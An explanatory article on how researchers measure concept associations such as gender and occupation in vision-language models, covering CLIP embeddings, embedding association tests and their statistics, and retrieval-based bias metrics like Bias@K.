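# How to measure which concepts a vision-language model associates

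## What does it mean for a model to associate two concepts?

A vision-language model processes both images and text. Examples include search models that match photographs with captions and chat assistants that answer questions about a picture. These models learn from very large collections of images with accompanying text, mostly from the web, and in doing so they come to link concepts, such as nurses with women or lemons with yellow. An association is a model's measurable tendency to treat two concepts as belonging together. An audit is a procedure that measures these associations and reports them as scores, images or words.

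The definition of an association doesn't specify how to measure one, and this causes much of the difficulty in the field. "The model associates nurse with woman" can describe distances between vectors, the training data, or the pictures generated when somebody types "a nurse". Researchers use the same verb for all three, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### Embeddings and CLIP

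A neural network computes with numbers, so it represents a whole image or text as a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely means anything by itself. The useful information is in the vector's direction relative to other vectors.

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

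cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths, the denominator, leaves a score that depends only on direction. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Suppose a toy model with two-number embeddings puts "nurse" at (3, 4), "woman" at (4, 3) and "man" at (5, 0). The cosine of nurse and woman is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of nurse and man is 15/25, or 0.60, so this model places nurse closer to woman than to man.

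Many of the embeddings that auditors study come from CLIP, a family of models with one encoder for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first of them on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. For each batch of N images and their N captions, the training procedure computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N × N table in which only N entries belong to true pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise those N similarities and lower the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each table had more than a billion entries.

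More exactly, the similarities in each row of the table become probabilities. If s_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, the probability that caption j belongs to image i is

p(j | i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

and the penalty for image i is −log p(i | i), which shrinks as the right caption becomes more probable. The same computation runs from captions to images, and the loss is the average of the two. Training also adjusts the temperature τ, which starts at 0.07. At that value a caption whose cosine is only 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times its probability, so modest-looking differences in cosine can decide a match.

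A model can learn to associate "nurse" with "woman" even though its training objective refers to neither. If most photographs with "nurse" in the caption show women, the encoders can lower the loss by giving the word an embedding similar to those of photographs of women in scrubs. Other texts that fit the same photographs, such as "woman", also end up with nearby embeddings.

### Chat models and image generators

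A chat model that accepts images is built around a language model, which handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), with one vector per token. To put a picture into the same form, the system also needs a vision encoder and a small connecting network. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists both as components of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. It is often a relative of CLIP. Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3, for example, both use versions of SigLIP, a CLIP variant. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that SigLIP replaces CLIP's choice among many captions with a yes-or-no judgement on each image-caption pair.

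The connecting network converts the patch vectors into visual tokens, which have the same width as the language model's own vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, visual tokens enter the language model's input just as word vectors do. They then pass through the same layers as the words of the question. The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. For a picture of 896 × 896 pixels, Gemma 3 computes 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL makes 1,024 tokens from the same picture and Qwen3-VL makes 784.

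At every layer, the network computes a new intermediate vector, called an activation, for every token. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers, so one picture yields 256 × 34, or 8,704, activations from its visual tokens alone, while CLIP outputs a single embedding. An auditor has to choose which activations to read. The distinction between chat models and embedding models has also become less clear. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) makes embeddings with a chat model by removing the part that outputs words and taking the vector at the last token.

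An association in a chat model can come from its vision encoder or from the text on which its language model was trained. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine image-captioning models by training only the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. Any link between "nurse" and "she" in one of those language models was therefore there before the captioning training.

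A text-to-image model works in the opposite direction. A common kind, the diffusion model, starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture, guided at each step by an embedding of the prompt. That embedding often comes from CLIP. Stable Diffusion, for example, used a CLIP text encoder without training it further (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*). An association in CLIP can therefore appear in the pictures, although the image-making network also learns associations of its own.

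A unified multimodal model both answers questions about images and generates them. These models differ in design, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three groups. Chameleon turns images into tokens like those for text and predicts both kinds in sequence. BAGEL runs text and images through one transformer, the standard network type for language models, but generates images by diffusion. In Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, a vision-language model computes internal vectors, and a separate diffusion network generates the image from them. Even BAGEL has different components for generating text and generating images, according to *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). A single product may therefore use different weights to describe a nurse than to draw one.

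### Five meanings of "associate"

Given these parts, "the model associates nurse with woman" can mean five things, and any of them could be true while the other four are false.

The two embeddings may lie close together. In CLIP, this means that the text "nurse" has a higher cosine similarity with "woman" than with "man". This can happen even if no caption in the training data pairs a nurse with a woman, because both words may appear in captions about hospitals, babies and patients. In that case, a test specifically for gender could fail to detect it in the activations for "nurse". The distance between the two vectors affects an output only if a program compares them.

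The concept "woman" may be readable from a model's activations when the input shows only a nurse. To test this, an auditor can train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from pictures of people whose gender is visible, then apply it to pictures of faceless figures in scrubs. If the probe mostly returns "woman", the activations contain information that the pictures did not supply. That information may be present in a middle layer but absent from the final embedding, and it may have no effect on the answer. It may also come from text-only training, in which case counting image–caption pairs would miss it. What can be read also depends on the method. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, the method of Krojer and colleagues gave an interpretable description for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for LogitLens, an older method that translates activations into the model's output vocabulary.

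The concepts "nurse" and "woman" co-occur in training data when they appear in the same image–caption pair. Co-occurrence is a property of the dataset, and a model trained on that data may learn the pattern only weakly or lose it in later training. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) labelled the perceived gender of people throughout a public set of about 400 million image–text pairs. Perceived gender is what an annotator or classifier assigns from appearance, and it may differ from the person's own gender. A linear fit on co-occurrences in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on it, leaving roughly a third unexplained.

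The model may draw or name a woman when asked only for a nurse. Users see this behavior directly, and it can occur even when the data and the model's representations are balanced. For example, a company could insert the word "female" into every request for a nurse before it reaches the image generator. The behavior also depends on how the request is worded, which can make it hard to say whether a model "says woman" for nurse. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four chat models on 60 pictures of nurses with no visible sign of gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models never assigned a gender and the fourth left it open in 92% of its answers. When required to guess the gender, the four models answered "female" for 67%, 65%, 53% and 42% of the pictures.

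Finally, changing the internal representation of nurse may change what the model outputs about women. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the auditor adds or removes a direction in the model's activations and checks whether the output changes. If removing the "nurse" direction makes the answer "woman" less likely, the nurse representation contributed to that answer. This influence can exist even when the model's answers look balanced, if later layers raise the probability of "man" about as much as the nurse representation raises the probability of "woman". A probe on an earlier layer could miss the influence, since it may only arise in later layers. A developer could even create it by editing the model's weights, without changing the training data or the text embeddings.

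The five often appear together because lopsided data can affect every later stage, but an audit that finds one has not established the others.

### Associations, errors and harms

The link between lemon and yellow is also an association, and a model without it would be worse at recognising lemons. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured associations in word embeddings. Some were morally neutral, as with flowers and insects, some were problematic, as with race and gender, and others matched facts such as the distribution of men and women over careers. The association between nurse and woman partly matches the facts, since women are 87.3% of nurses in the US labour statistics that Marin-Llobet and colleagues use. A model that guesses "woman" for every American nurse whose face isn't shown will be right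 about most of them but wrong about all the men.

A true and harmless association can also produce a false answer. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed an early CLIP model 494 pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had it pick the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP was almost always right when a picture showed a single object, but with two it did worse than chance. About 80% of the time it picked the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon beside an eggplant. They think this happens because the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture and "purple" accounts for the eggplant, so "purple lemon" matches the whole scene better than "yellow lemon". When they used fruit in unnatural colours, CLIP chose between the two colours more or less at random.

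Whether an association harms people depends on who sees the resulting errors and how they react, which an association score does not measure. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) criticise researchers for relying on their own intuitions about which links, such as women and nursing, are stereotypes. They surveyed 80 people in the United States about 80 everyday objects. More than half of the respondents called 13 of the objects, including handbags and trucks, gender stereotypes, and none did so for 18 others, including keyboards and carrots. In later experiments, participants saw image-search results that contained errors. Errors that reinforced a stereotype barely changed beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, but participants, especially women, experienced them as more harmful. Some errors that went against a stereotype, such as cosmetics wrongly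 detected on a man, bothered men more.

### Why and how people audit associations

Companies reuse embeddings, which is one reason to audit them. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLIP-style model that Pinterest trained on about 890 million images. Its embeddings feed dozens of production models across the home feed, search, related items and advertising, and a skewed embedding for nurses could affect any of them. *Beyond Text* (2026) describes a product search that handles roughly 2,000 queries a second. It runs CLIP's text encoder on each query and retrieves the best-matching items from an index of embeddings, so it produces no text that a reviewer could check for stereotypes.

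A chat model can write a neutral sentence even when its internal representation is not neutral. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that training may suppress a bias only in the output, so a different prompt, an unclear picture or further fine-tuning could bring it back. Their results for pictures of nurses, where neutral descriptions were followed by gendered guesses, are at least consistent with this.

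Audits fall into five main families. Embedding association tests compare how close two groups of concepts are to two sets of attributes in embedding space. Image synthesis by optimisation adjusts pixels until the model's representation of the picture matches a chosen target, such as the embedding of "nurse", and produces an image for people to inspect. Audits of activations use probes, or sparse autoencoders that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and sometimes add interventions. To audit generated images, researchers request many pictures of, for example, a nurse and label what appears in them. Audits of training data count how often two concepts appear in the same image–caption pair.

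## How are associations read from distances between embeddings?

Embedding association tests are based on a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People sort words into categories as fast as they can, and they are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in response time as a sign of which concepts people link, and they report it as an effect size, which is the difference divided by a measure of spread. The original study had 32 participants and found effect sizes of 1.35 for flowers and insects and 1.66 for musical instruments and weapons, both well above the 0.8 that is conventionally considered large.

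*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the 2017 paper by Caliskan and colleagues, replaced response times with cosine similarities. It used GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings that represents each of 2.2 million words with 300 numbers and was trained on 840 billion words of web text. It kept the psychologists' word lists: 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words such as "caress" and 25 unpleasant ones such as "filth". Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The same was true of instruments compared with weapons (1.53), and men's names were more closely associated with career words, and women's with family words (1.81). A second set of embeddings, word2vec, also produced large and statistically significant effects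 in every test.

The effect sizes of 1.50 for GloVe and 1.35 for people can be compared in direction but not in magnitude. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly because the subjects are words in the embedding test and people in the human test.

### The effect size d

The test needs four sets. X and Y are the targets, the two groups of concepts under comparison, and A and B are the attributes. Suppose an auditor of a CLIP model takes two photographs of ducks as X, two photographs of woodpeckers as Y, the texts "lake" and "sea" as A, and the texts "forest" and "tree" as B. For each photograph w, the auditor computes

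s(w, A, B) = mean_{a ∈ A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b ∈ B} cos(w, b)

The first term is the photograph's average similarity to the water texts and the second its average similarity to the woodland texts, so a positive s means that the photograph lies closer to water. The effect size compares the two groups of birds:

d = [mean_{x ∈ X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y ∈ Y} s(y, A, B)] / SD_{w ∈ X ∪ Y} s(w, A, B)

The numerator is the difference between the average duck score and the average woodpecker score. The denominator is the standard deviation of the duck and woodpecker scores combined.

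Suppose the ducks score 0.06 and 0.04 and the woodpeckers 0.01 and −0.01. The group means are 0.05 and 0, so the gap is 0.05. The mean of all four scores is 0.025, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.0029. Dividing by three (one less than the number of items) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0311. The effect size d is then 0.05 / 0.0311, or about 1.61. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies this sample version. Some authors divide by the full number of items instead, which here would give 1.86. With 50 items the two versions differ by only 1%.

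If every score is divided by ten, the gap shrinks to 0.005 and the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so d is still 1.61. This is because d measures how consistent a difference is, not how large. Size does matter when CLIP matches captions to images. At CLIP's starting temperature, a cosine lead of 0.05 about doubles a caption's probability relative to its rival, whereas a lead of 0.005 raises it by about 7%. d can also change while the gap stays the same. If the ducks score 0.10 and 0.00 and the woodpeckers 0.05 and −0.05, the gap is still 0.05, but the extra scatter lowers d to 0.77.

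Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that d always lies between −2 and 2 when the formula divides by the full number of items. It reaches those limits only when all the items within each group have identical scores. They also tested two selections of job titles on DistilBERT, a small language model. The selection in which stereotypically male and female jobs separated more cleanly had the lower d, because d depends on the variation within each group as well as on the separation between them.

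Because d compares X with Y, it also fails to detect associations the two groups share. If all four bird scores were 0.10 higher, every photograph would be clearly closer to water, but d would still be 1.61. If one duck and one woodpecker score 0.05 and the other two birds score −0.05, d is zero even though each photograph is closer to one concept than the other. *The SAME score* (2022) concludes that a high d is good evidence of an association, while a low one means little. It advises against using d to rank models or to judge whether an attempt to remove bias has worked.

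Some variants avoid some of these problems. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), which extends the test to generated video, includes a single-category version that drops Y and divides the mean score of X by the standard deviation within X. This version detects a lean that both groups share, but its values are on another scale, so the two ducks alone would get about 3.5. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) skips the standardisation and reports each statement's mean cosine similarity to male faces minus its mean similarity to female faces, optionally averaged over several neutral wordings. Raw differences preserve size, but they are hard to compare between models. Schröder and colleagues show that s can never exceed the length of the difference between the average A vector and the average B vector (after scaling each attribute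 vector to length 1). A model that places male and female faces far apart can therefore give larger scores to everything. It is sensible to report the raw gap next to d.

### Significance and the choice of words

The usual significance test pools the targets and splits them again into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a larger difference than the real one. Four birds can be split in only six ways, so even a perfect separation has a one-in-six chance of occurring at random. With 25 flowers and 25 insects there are about 126 trillion splits, so a tiny p-value is informative.

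*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives an extreme case of this weakness. With one word in each of the four sets, d is always exactly 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. When the paper compared "door" with "curtain", "door" came out as the more male word if the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but as the more female word if they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum d and a p-value of 0. The apparent certainty is an artefact, because two words allow only two splits and the p-value can therefore only be 0 or 0.5. Published tests use longer lists, which makes such a reversal less likely, but the result can still depend on which words the researchers choose.

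The same authors found a subtler problem with word frequency. For embeddings like GloVe, which derive from co-occurrence counts, they proved that a neutral word has the same cosine similarity to two attribute words only if those two words are equally common in the training text. "Man" and "woman" roughly meet that condition, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not. The proof doesn't cover CLIP, whose encoders learn differently, so how much frequency distorts tests on CLIP is an open question.

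*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that the test began as a way to show that text alone can reproduce a known human result, and that researchers later repurposed it to predict bias. A consistent difference on well-chosen words is enough for the first purpose, but prediction requires numbers that are comparable across models and word lists, which the effect size d often fails to provide.

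### From words to pictures

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) applied the same formulas to image embeddings. The paper tested two models trained without labels on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs: iGPT, which predicts the next pixel, and SimCLRv2, which learns to match altered copies of the same photograph. Neither was trained on captions, so any association had to come from the photographs.

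Finding pictures for a concept is harder than finding words. A Google image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so Steed and Caliskan searched instead for concrete words that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant, such as "rainbow" and "morgue". For people and objects, they preferred plain backgrounds because the background can affect the result. If the ducks in the example above are swimming on a lake, the water could produce the whole effect. They note that a positive result applies to the sampled images, and extends to the concept only if those images represent it well.

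Of the 15 human biases they tried to replicate, eight appeared in at least one of the two models. Their threshold for significance was a lenient p < 0.1, but seven of the eight had a p-value of 0.01 or less in one model. They also shuffled the flower and insect test at random 1,000 times and found false positives at about the expected rates, 10.3% at p < 0.1 and 1.2% at p < 0.01. This check supports the statistics but doesn't test whether the pictures represent the right concepts.

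The two models often disagreed, although they had learned from the same photographs. For flowers and insects, d was 1.69 in SimCLRv2 and 0.34 in iGPT. For thin and fat people, with pleasant and unpleasant pictures as attributes, d was −0.30 in SimCLRv2 and 1.67 in iGPT. The result also depends partly on which layer the embedding comes from. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's embeddings from the 20th of its 48 layers, where they are most useful for recognising objects, and found very little significant bias in the features that iGPT uses to predict pixels. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) also treats the choice of layer as crucial, and says it must depend on the model and how it was trained.

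A change of photographs could matter even more than a change of model. With six photographs per group, the test of European Americans and African Americans against pleasant and unpleasant pictures gave a d of −0.62 in iGPT, far from significant. With a new set of 40 photographs per group, d was 1.16 with p < 0.001, in the direction of the human bias. In the test that linked men with science and women with the liberal arts, d fell from 0.44 with the first set of photographs to 0.00 with a set that contained equal numbers of Black and White people.

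### Words that depend on a picture

Some models process an image and a text together, so the embedding of "lawyer" changes with the picture beside it. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, adapted the test to two of these models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT. Two genders and two occupations give four embeddings in a text-only model but twelve in a joint one, because each word can come with several kinds of picture, and this allows many more comparisons. Ross and colleagues collected 10,228 images, mostly from Google, after finding that two standard captioned datasets, COCO and Conceptual Captions, were not diverse enough for most of the tests.

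The first comparison averaged over pictures of both genders. On the gender and occupation test, d was 1.80 for ViLBERT and 0.91 for VisualBERT at the level of single words. The second gave the models evidence against the stereotype by comparing "woman" only with occupation words beside pictures of women in those jobs, and "man" only with those beside pictures of men. If pictures could override the association, d should have dropped towards zero, but it was still 1.77 for ViLBERT and 0.79 for VisualBERT.

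The third comparison held the word fixed and swapped the pictures to see how much the score changed. On the Google images, most differences were not significant (−0.25 for ViLBERT and 0.15 for VisualBERT on gender and occupation), and Ross and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from language. But with pictures from Conceptual Captions, part of ViLBERT's training data, the same comparison gave a d of 1.89 for that model, which suggests that the pictures did matter there.

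Ross and colleagues also ran every test on three kinds of text embedding: a single word, a whole sentence, and a word taken from inside a sentence. For European American and African American names and words about competence, ViLBERT's scores in the first comparison were 0.87, 0.25 and −1.21, in that order, and VisualBERT's were 0.61, 0.24 and 1.50. They don't know which kind of embedding is most sensitive, or which best predicts what a larger system would do.

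### 131 CLIP models

With CLIP, the targets can be images or texts, and so can the attributes. Girrbach and colleagues recount that earlier researchers used the test to study, for example, whether CLIP equates being American with being White. Most such work covered only a few models. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tests on each of 131 CLIP models, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. The models have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and together cover 26 training datasets.

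Every test used pleasant and unpleasant stimuli as attributes. The target pairs were flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, women and men, European Americans and African Americans, and young and old people. Ghate and colleagues ordered each pair so that a positive d matches the direction found in people. They tested each pair in all four combinations of image and text, and used several word lists for some of them.

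| Targets (first group expected to be more pleasant) | Mean d | Standard deviation | Combinations with a negative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 | None |
| Flowers, insects | 1.34 | 0.45 | None |
| Women, men | 0.36 | 0.46 | None |
| European American, African American | 0.25 | 0.55 | Photographs of people with words as attributes |
| Young, old | 0.01 | 0.74 | Photographs of people with words or pictures as attributes |

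Overall, 78.86% of the 3,406 results were in the same direction as the human association. This counts any effect size d above zero, however small, so half of the results would pass by chance. The tests on flowers and instruments, which make up eight of the 26, also raise the figure considerably. If all of their results were positive, as their averages suggest nearly all were, then about 69% of the results on social groups were positive.

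Ghate and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by replacing the attributes with pictures and words that people had rated for pleasantness. The pictures came from OASIS, a set of 900 photographs rated by 822 people, and the words came from a lexicon. The team used the 25 most pleasant and the 25 least pleasant of each, and put the words into neutral sentences such as "This is the word love". The variance of d across all models and tests fell by 4.8%, from 0.62 to 0.59. In the text-only tests it fell by 34%. The share of results with a d of at least 0.2 rose from 67.88% to 70.23%.

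So better attributes helped a little, mainly with text, but most of the variation remained. Some of it must be real, since the models and tests differ. Human ratings also control for only one property of a picture. Nine of the 25 pleasant photographs show lakes, and two show babies, which confounds pleasantness with youth in a test of young against old. Two of the unpleasant photographs show Ku Klux Klan rallies, which confounds unpleasantness with race in a test about race. Asking people about the results is a more direct check than rating the stimuli. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* did this for videos of occupations and awards, and human annotators agreed with the direction of the biases that the test found significant.

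### When the sign changes

The age results are the clearest evidence that a model's association between two concepts can depend on the stimuli used to measure it. On average, young people were closer to pleasant stimuli when the targets were names, while old people were closer when the targets were photographs. The overall mean of 0.01 averages these opposite results, so it doesn't show that the model is neutral.

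Ghate and colleagues suggest that names typical of older people are rare in training text, so the models may represent them poorly, while a photograph carries richer information about age. That may be right, but a few unrepresentative photographs could also explain a reversal in CLIP. The photographs of people come from Steed and Caliskan's tests, which had only six per group for both race and age, and using a different set changed the race result in iGPT from −0.62 to 1.16. Repeating the test with several independent sets of photographs would distinguish between the two explanations.

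Names and portraits are different inputs, and nothing in CLIP's training forces them to have the same neighbours, so the two measurements can both be correct even when they point in opposite directions. The more relevant one is whichever better resembles the intended use. Text-based image search compares photographs with words, so the closest match is the tests with photographs as targets and words as attributes. In those tests, the averages for both race and age ran against the direction of human associations, whereas an auditor who tested only names would have predicted that they followed it.

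### Which models score higher

Ghate and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts d from a model's training data, architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs, with a separate baseline for each combination of test and modality. The main predictor was the family of the training dataset. They compared each family with CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image–text pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a neutral placeholder. On average, d was 0.61 higher for models trained on "dfn" data than for those trained on CC12M. It was 0.40 higher for CommonPool, 0.35 higher for OpenAI's original CLIP data and 0.33 higher for the LAION datasets.

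The dfn dataset consists of training pairs that a neural network selected from CommonPool for quality, and models trained on it are unusually accurate. Ghate and colleagues infer that such filtering makes societal biases worse. The regression supports a weaker claim because it pools all the tests, so a higher d for flowers and insects raises the coefficient just as a higher d for race does. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, since the 95% interval for dfn (0.38 to 0.84) overlaps widely with that for CommonPool (0.19 to 0.61). Finding out what in a dataset raises the scores would require counting co-occurrences in the data itself.

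Architecture and number of parameters made no significant difference. The number of training pairs had a p-value of 0.037, which misses the study's 1% threshold but would pass the more common 5% one. Berg and colleagues had earlier compared nine CLIP models and found less bias in those trained on larger datasets. Across the 131 models, the estimated effect of a larger dataset is a small increase in bias.

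Ghate and colleagues also report that d often correlates with "downstream performance", meaning accuracy on VTAB+, a collection of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks that range from everyday objects to signs of diabetic eye disease. More accurate models had higher effect sizes for instruments and weapons (correlations of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the modality) and for flowers and insects (0.44 to 0.69), roughly as expected if better models represent such objects more consistently. The pattern did not hold consistently for social groups. The correlation for race was 0.35 when both targets and attributes were images, and most of the others for race and age were not significant. For gender it was −0.51 with photographs as targets and words as attributes, and −0.27 with text alone, so more accurate models tended less strongly to place women closer than men to pleasant stimuli.

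VTAB+ measures whether a model gives the right answer, so a correlation with VTAB+ scores is no evidence about biased behaviour, such as returning mostly women in a search for "nurse". *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines biased behaviour by tracing associations from the embeddings to image retrieval results.

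## Do embedding scores predict bias in image search and classification?

An embedding test measures distances between vectors. To measure what people see when they use a search engine, auditors run a model on labelled images and count the outcomes, such as how many results for "a person is cooking" show men. Researchers call the embedding scores intrinsic and the outcome scores extrinsic. If intrinsic scores reliably predicted extrinsic ones, auditors could skip the labelled images.

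### Gender-neutral searches and Bias@K

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, searched for pictures with queries that give no hint of gender. They took captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, and neutralised them, so that a man on a moped became a person on a moped. CLIP then ranked the test photographs by their cosine similarity to each caption. If N_m of the top K pictures show only men and N_f show only women, the score for query c is

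Δ_K(c) = (N_m − N_f) / (N_m + N_f)

Pictures of mixed groups or of no people don't count, and a search that returns only such pictures has a Δ_K of 0. Bias@K is the average of Δ_K over all queries. It ranges from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men).

When CLIP searched pools of 1,000 photographs, its Bias@10 was 0.2648. Wang and colleagues describe this as about 6.4 out of 10 retrieved images showing men. The formula gives (1 + 0.2648)/2, or 63%, and counts only pictures that show a single gender. Searches that return no such pictures score zero, which lowers the average. If a fifth of the searches scored zero for this reason, the rest would average 0.33, which corresponds to 67% men.

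Whether 63% is high depends on how many of the available photographs show men. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had people label perceived gender in the 15,762 COCO validation images that show a person at a reasonable size. They labeled 47.4% of the images male, 21.0% female, and the rest mixed or unclear, so 69% of the images with a single gender label showed men. If the test photographs are similar, random selection would return a higher share of men than CLIP did.

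Even a perfect search would not score zero, because every query is a rewritten caption of one photograph in the pool, and that photograph is the right answer whoever it shows. Among the labelled images, the share showing men is 26.4 percentage points higher than the share showing women. Those images make up 39% of the validation set, so if the others count as neutral, a model that always ranked the right photograph first would have a Bias@1 of about 0.10, compared with 0.09 for CLIP. Pool size also affects the score. CLIP's Bias@10 fell from 0.26 to 0.21 when it searched all 5,000 test photographs at once instead of five pools of 1,000.

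The gender labels are another weakness. Wang and colleagues counted a picture as male if at least one of its captions used a masculine word and none used a feminine one. But *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) reports that COCO's captioners sometimes guessed a gender from the context when the picture didn't show it. If they wrote "man" for a snowboarder in a helmet and goggles, their own association entered the labels. Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 caption-based labels from earlier work with their human labels. The two agreed for 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other for 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender label.

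Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, separated bias caused by the model from bias caused by the mix of images being searched. They searched a collection of Google Images results for 45 occupations. For "engineer", CLIP tended to give pictures of men higher similarity scores. Removing the embedding entries that carry the most information about gender nearly eliminated this tendency, but the results for most occupations still had a bias of around 0.4, which matched the imbalance in the collection.

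They then changed only how pictures are selected. Their program adds the best-matching man and the best-matching woman as a pair, then the next best of each, and so on. In one version, this cut the average bias from 0.62 to 0.06, but the share of relevant pictures it found also fell, from 58% to 46%. An embedding association test would give the same result before and after this change, because CLIP's vectors stay the same.

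Both teams treat equal numbers of men and women as the ideal. Kong and colleagues reject the image pool's proportions as a standard because the way people collected the pictures may have been biased. Equal numbers are a reasonable goal for a search page, but an audit of what the model itself associates has to compare the results with the pool's proportions.

Wang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on how many men are in the pool. For each occupation, they compared the word's average similarity to pictures of men in that job with its average similarity to pictures of women in it. The absolute difference averaged 0.0111. At CLIP's starting temperature, a difference of that size raises a match's relative probability by about 17%. But the pictures of men and women may differ in more than gender. If the male chemists stand in laboratories and the female chemists pose against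 a white wall, the laboratory could explain the gap.

### Image sets built for audits

One solution is to remove the surroundings by using photographs of faces. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs balanced by gender and across seven racial groups, with So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in nine categories such as occupation, health and criminal justice. For each word, a CLIP model retrieves the closest faces and the auditor counts who appears in them. There are 14 combinations of race and gender, so each should supply about 7% of the results if the model associates the word equally with all of them. For "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, linked "homemaker" to women, and to Indian women far more than to others.

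A balanced pool removes the problem that affects Bias@K on COCO, and a long word list can reveal associations that nobody thought to test, such as the one between homemakers and Indian women. But the list still reflects its makers' choices. Hamidieh and colleagues took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of the suggestions they got from GPT-3.5, and they acknowledge a Western slant.

They argue that any association must come from the model because the pictures contain only faces. That goes too far, since faces also differ in expression, age, lighting and image quality, which may vary between groups in photographs from Flickr. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* avoids FairFace because its images are visually noisy and its labels don't come from the people shown. A search also has to return results even when no face is correct, as with "terrorist", so the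 top of the ranking may reflect very small differences in similarity.

*VisoGender* (2023) has 690 images of people in workplaces, covering 23 occupations and labeled by perceived gender. The model's task is to choose between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". Since the doctor is visible, one caption is correct, and an auditor can count errors for men and women separately without having to decide on an ideal gender proportion. The set is balanced by perceived gender, but its female and male doctors may still be in different surroundings.

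Other images show two people, with captions such as "the doctor and her patient". Girrbach and colleagues report that CLIP-style models struggle with these scenes. A stereotype could be responsible, but the models could also simply be failing to work out which person is the doctor. If the doctor is a man and the patient a woman, both "his" and "her" match somebody in the picture.

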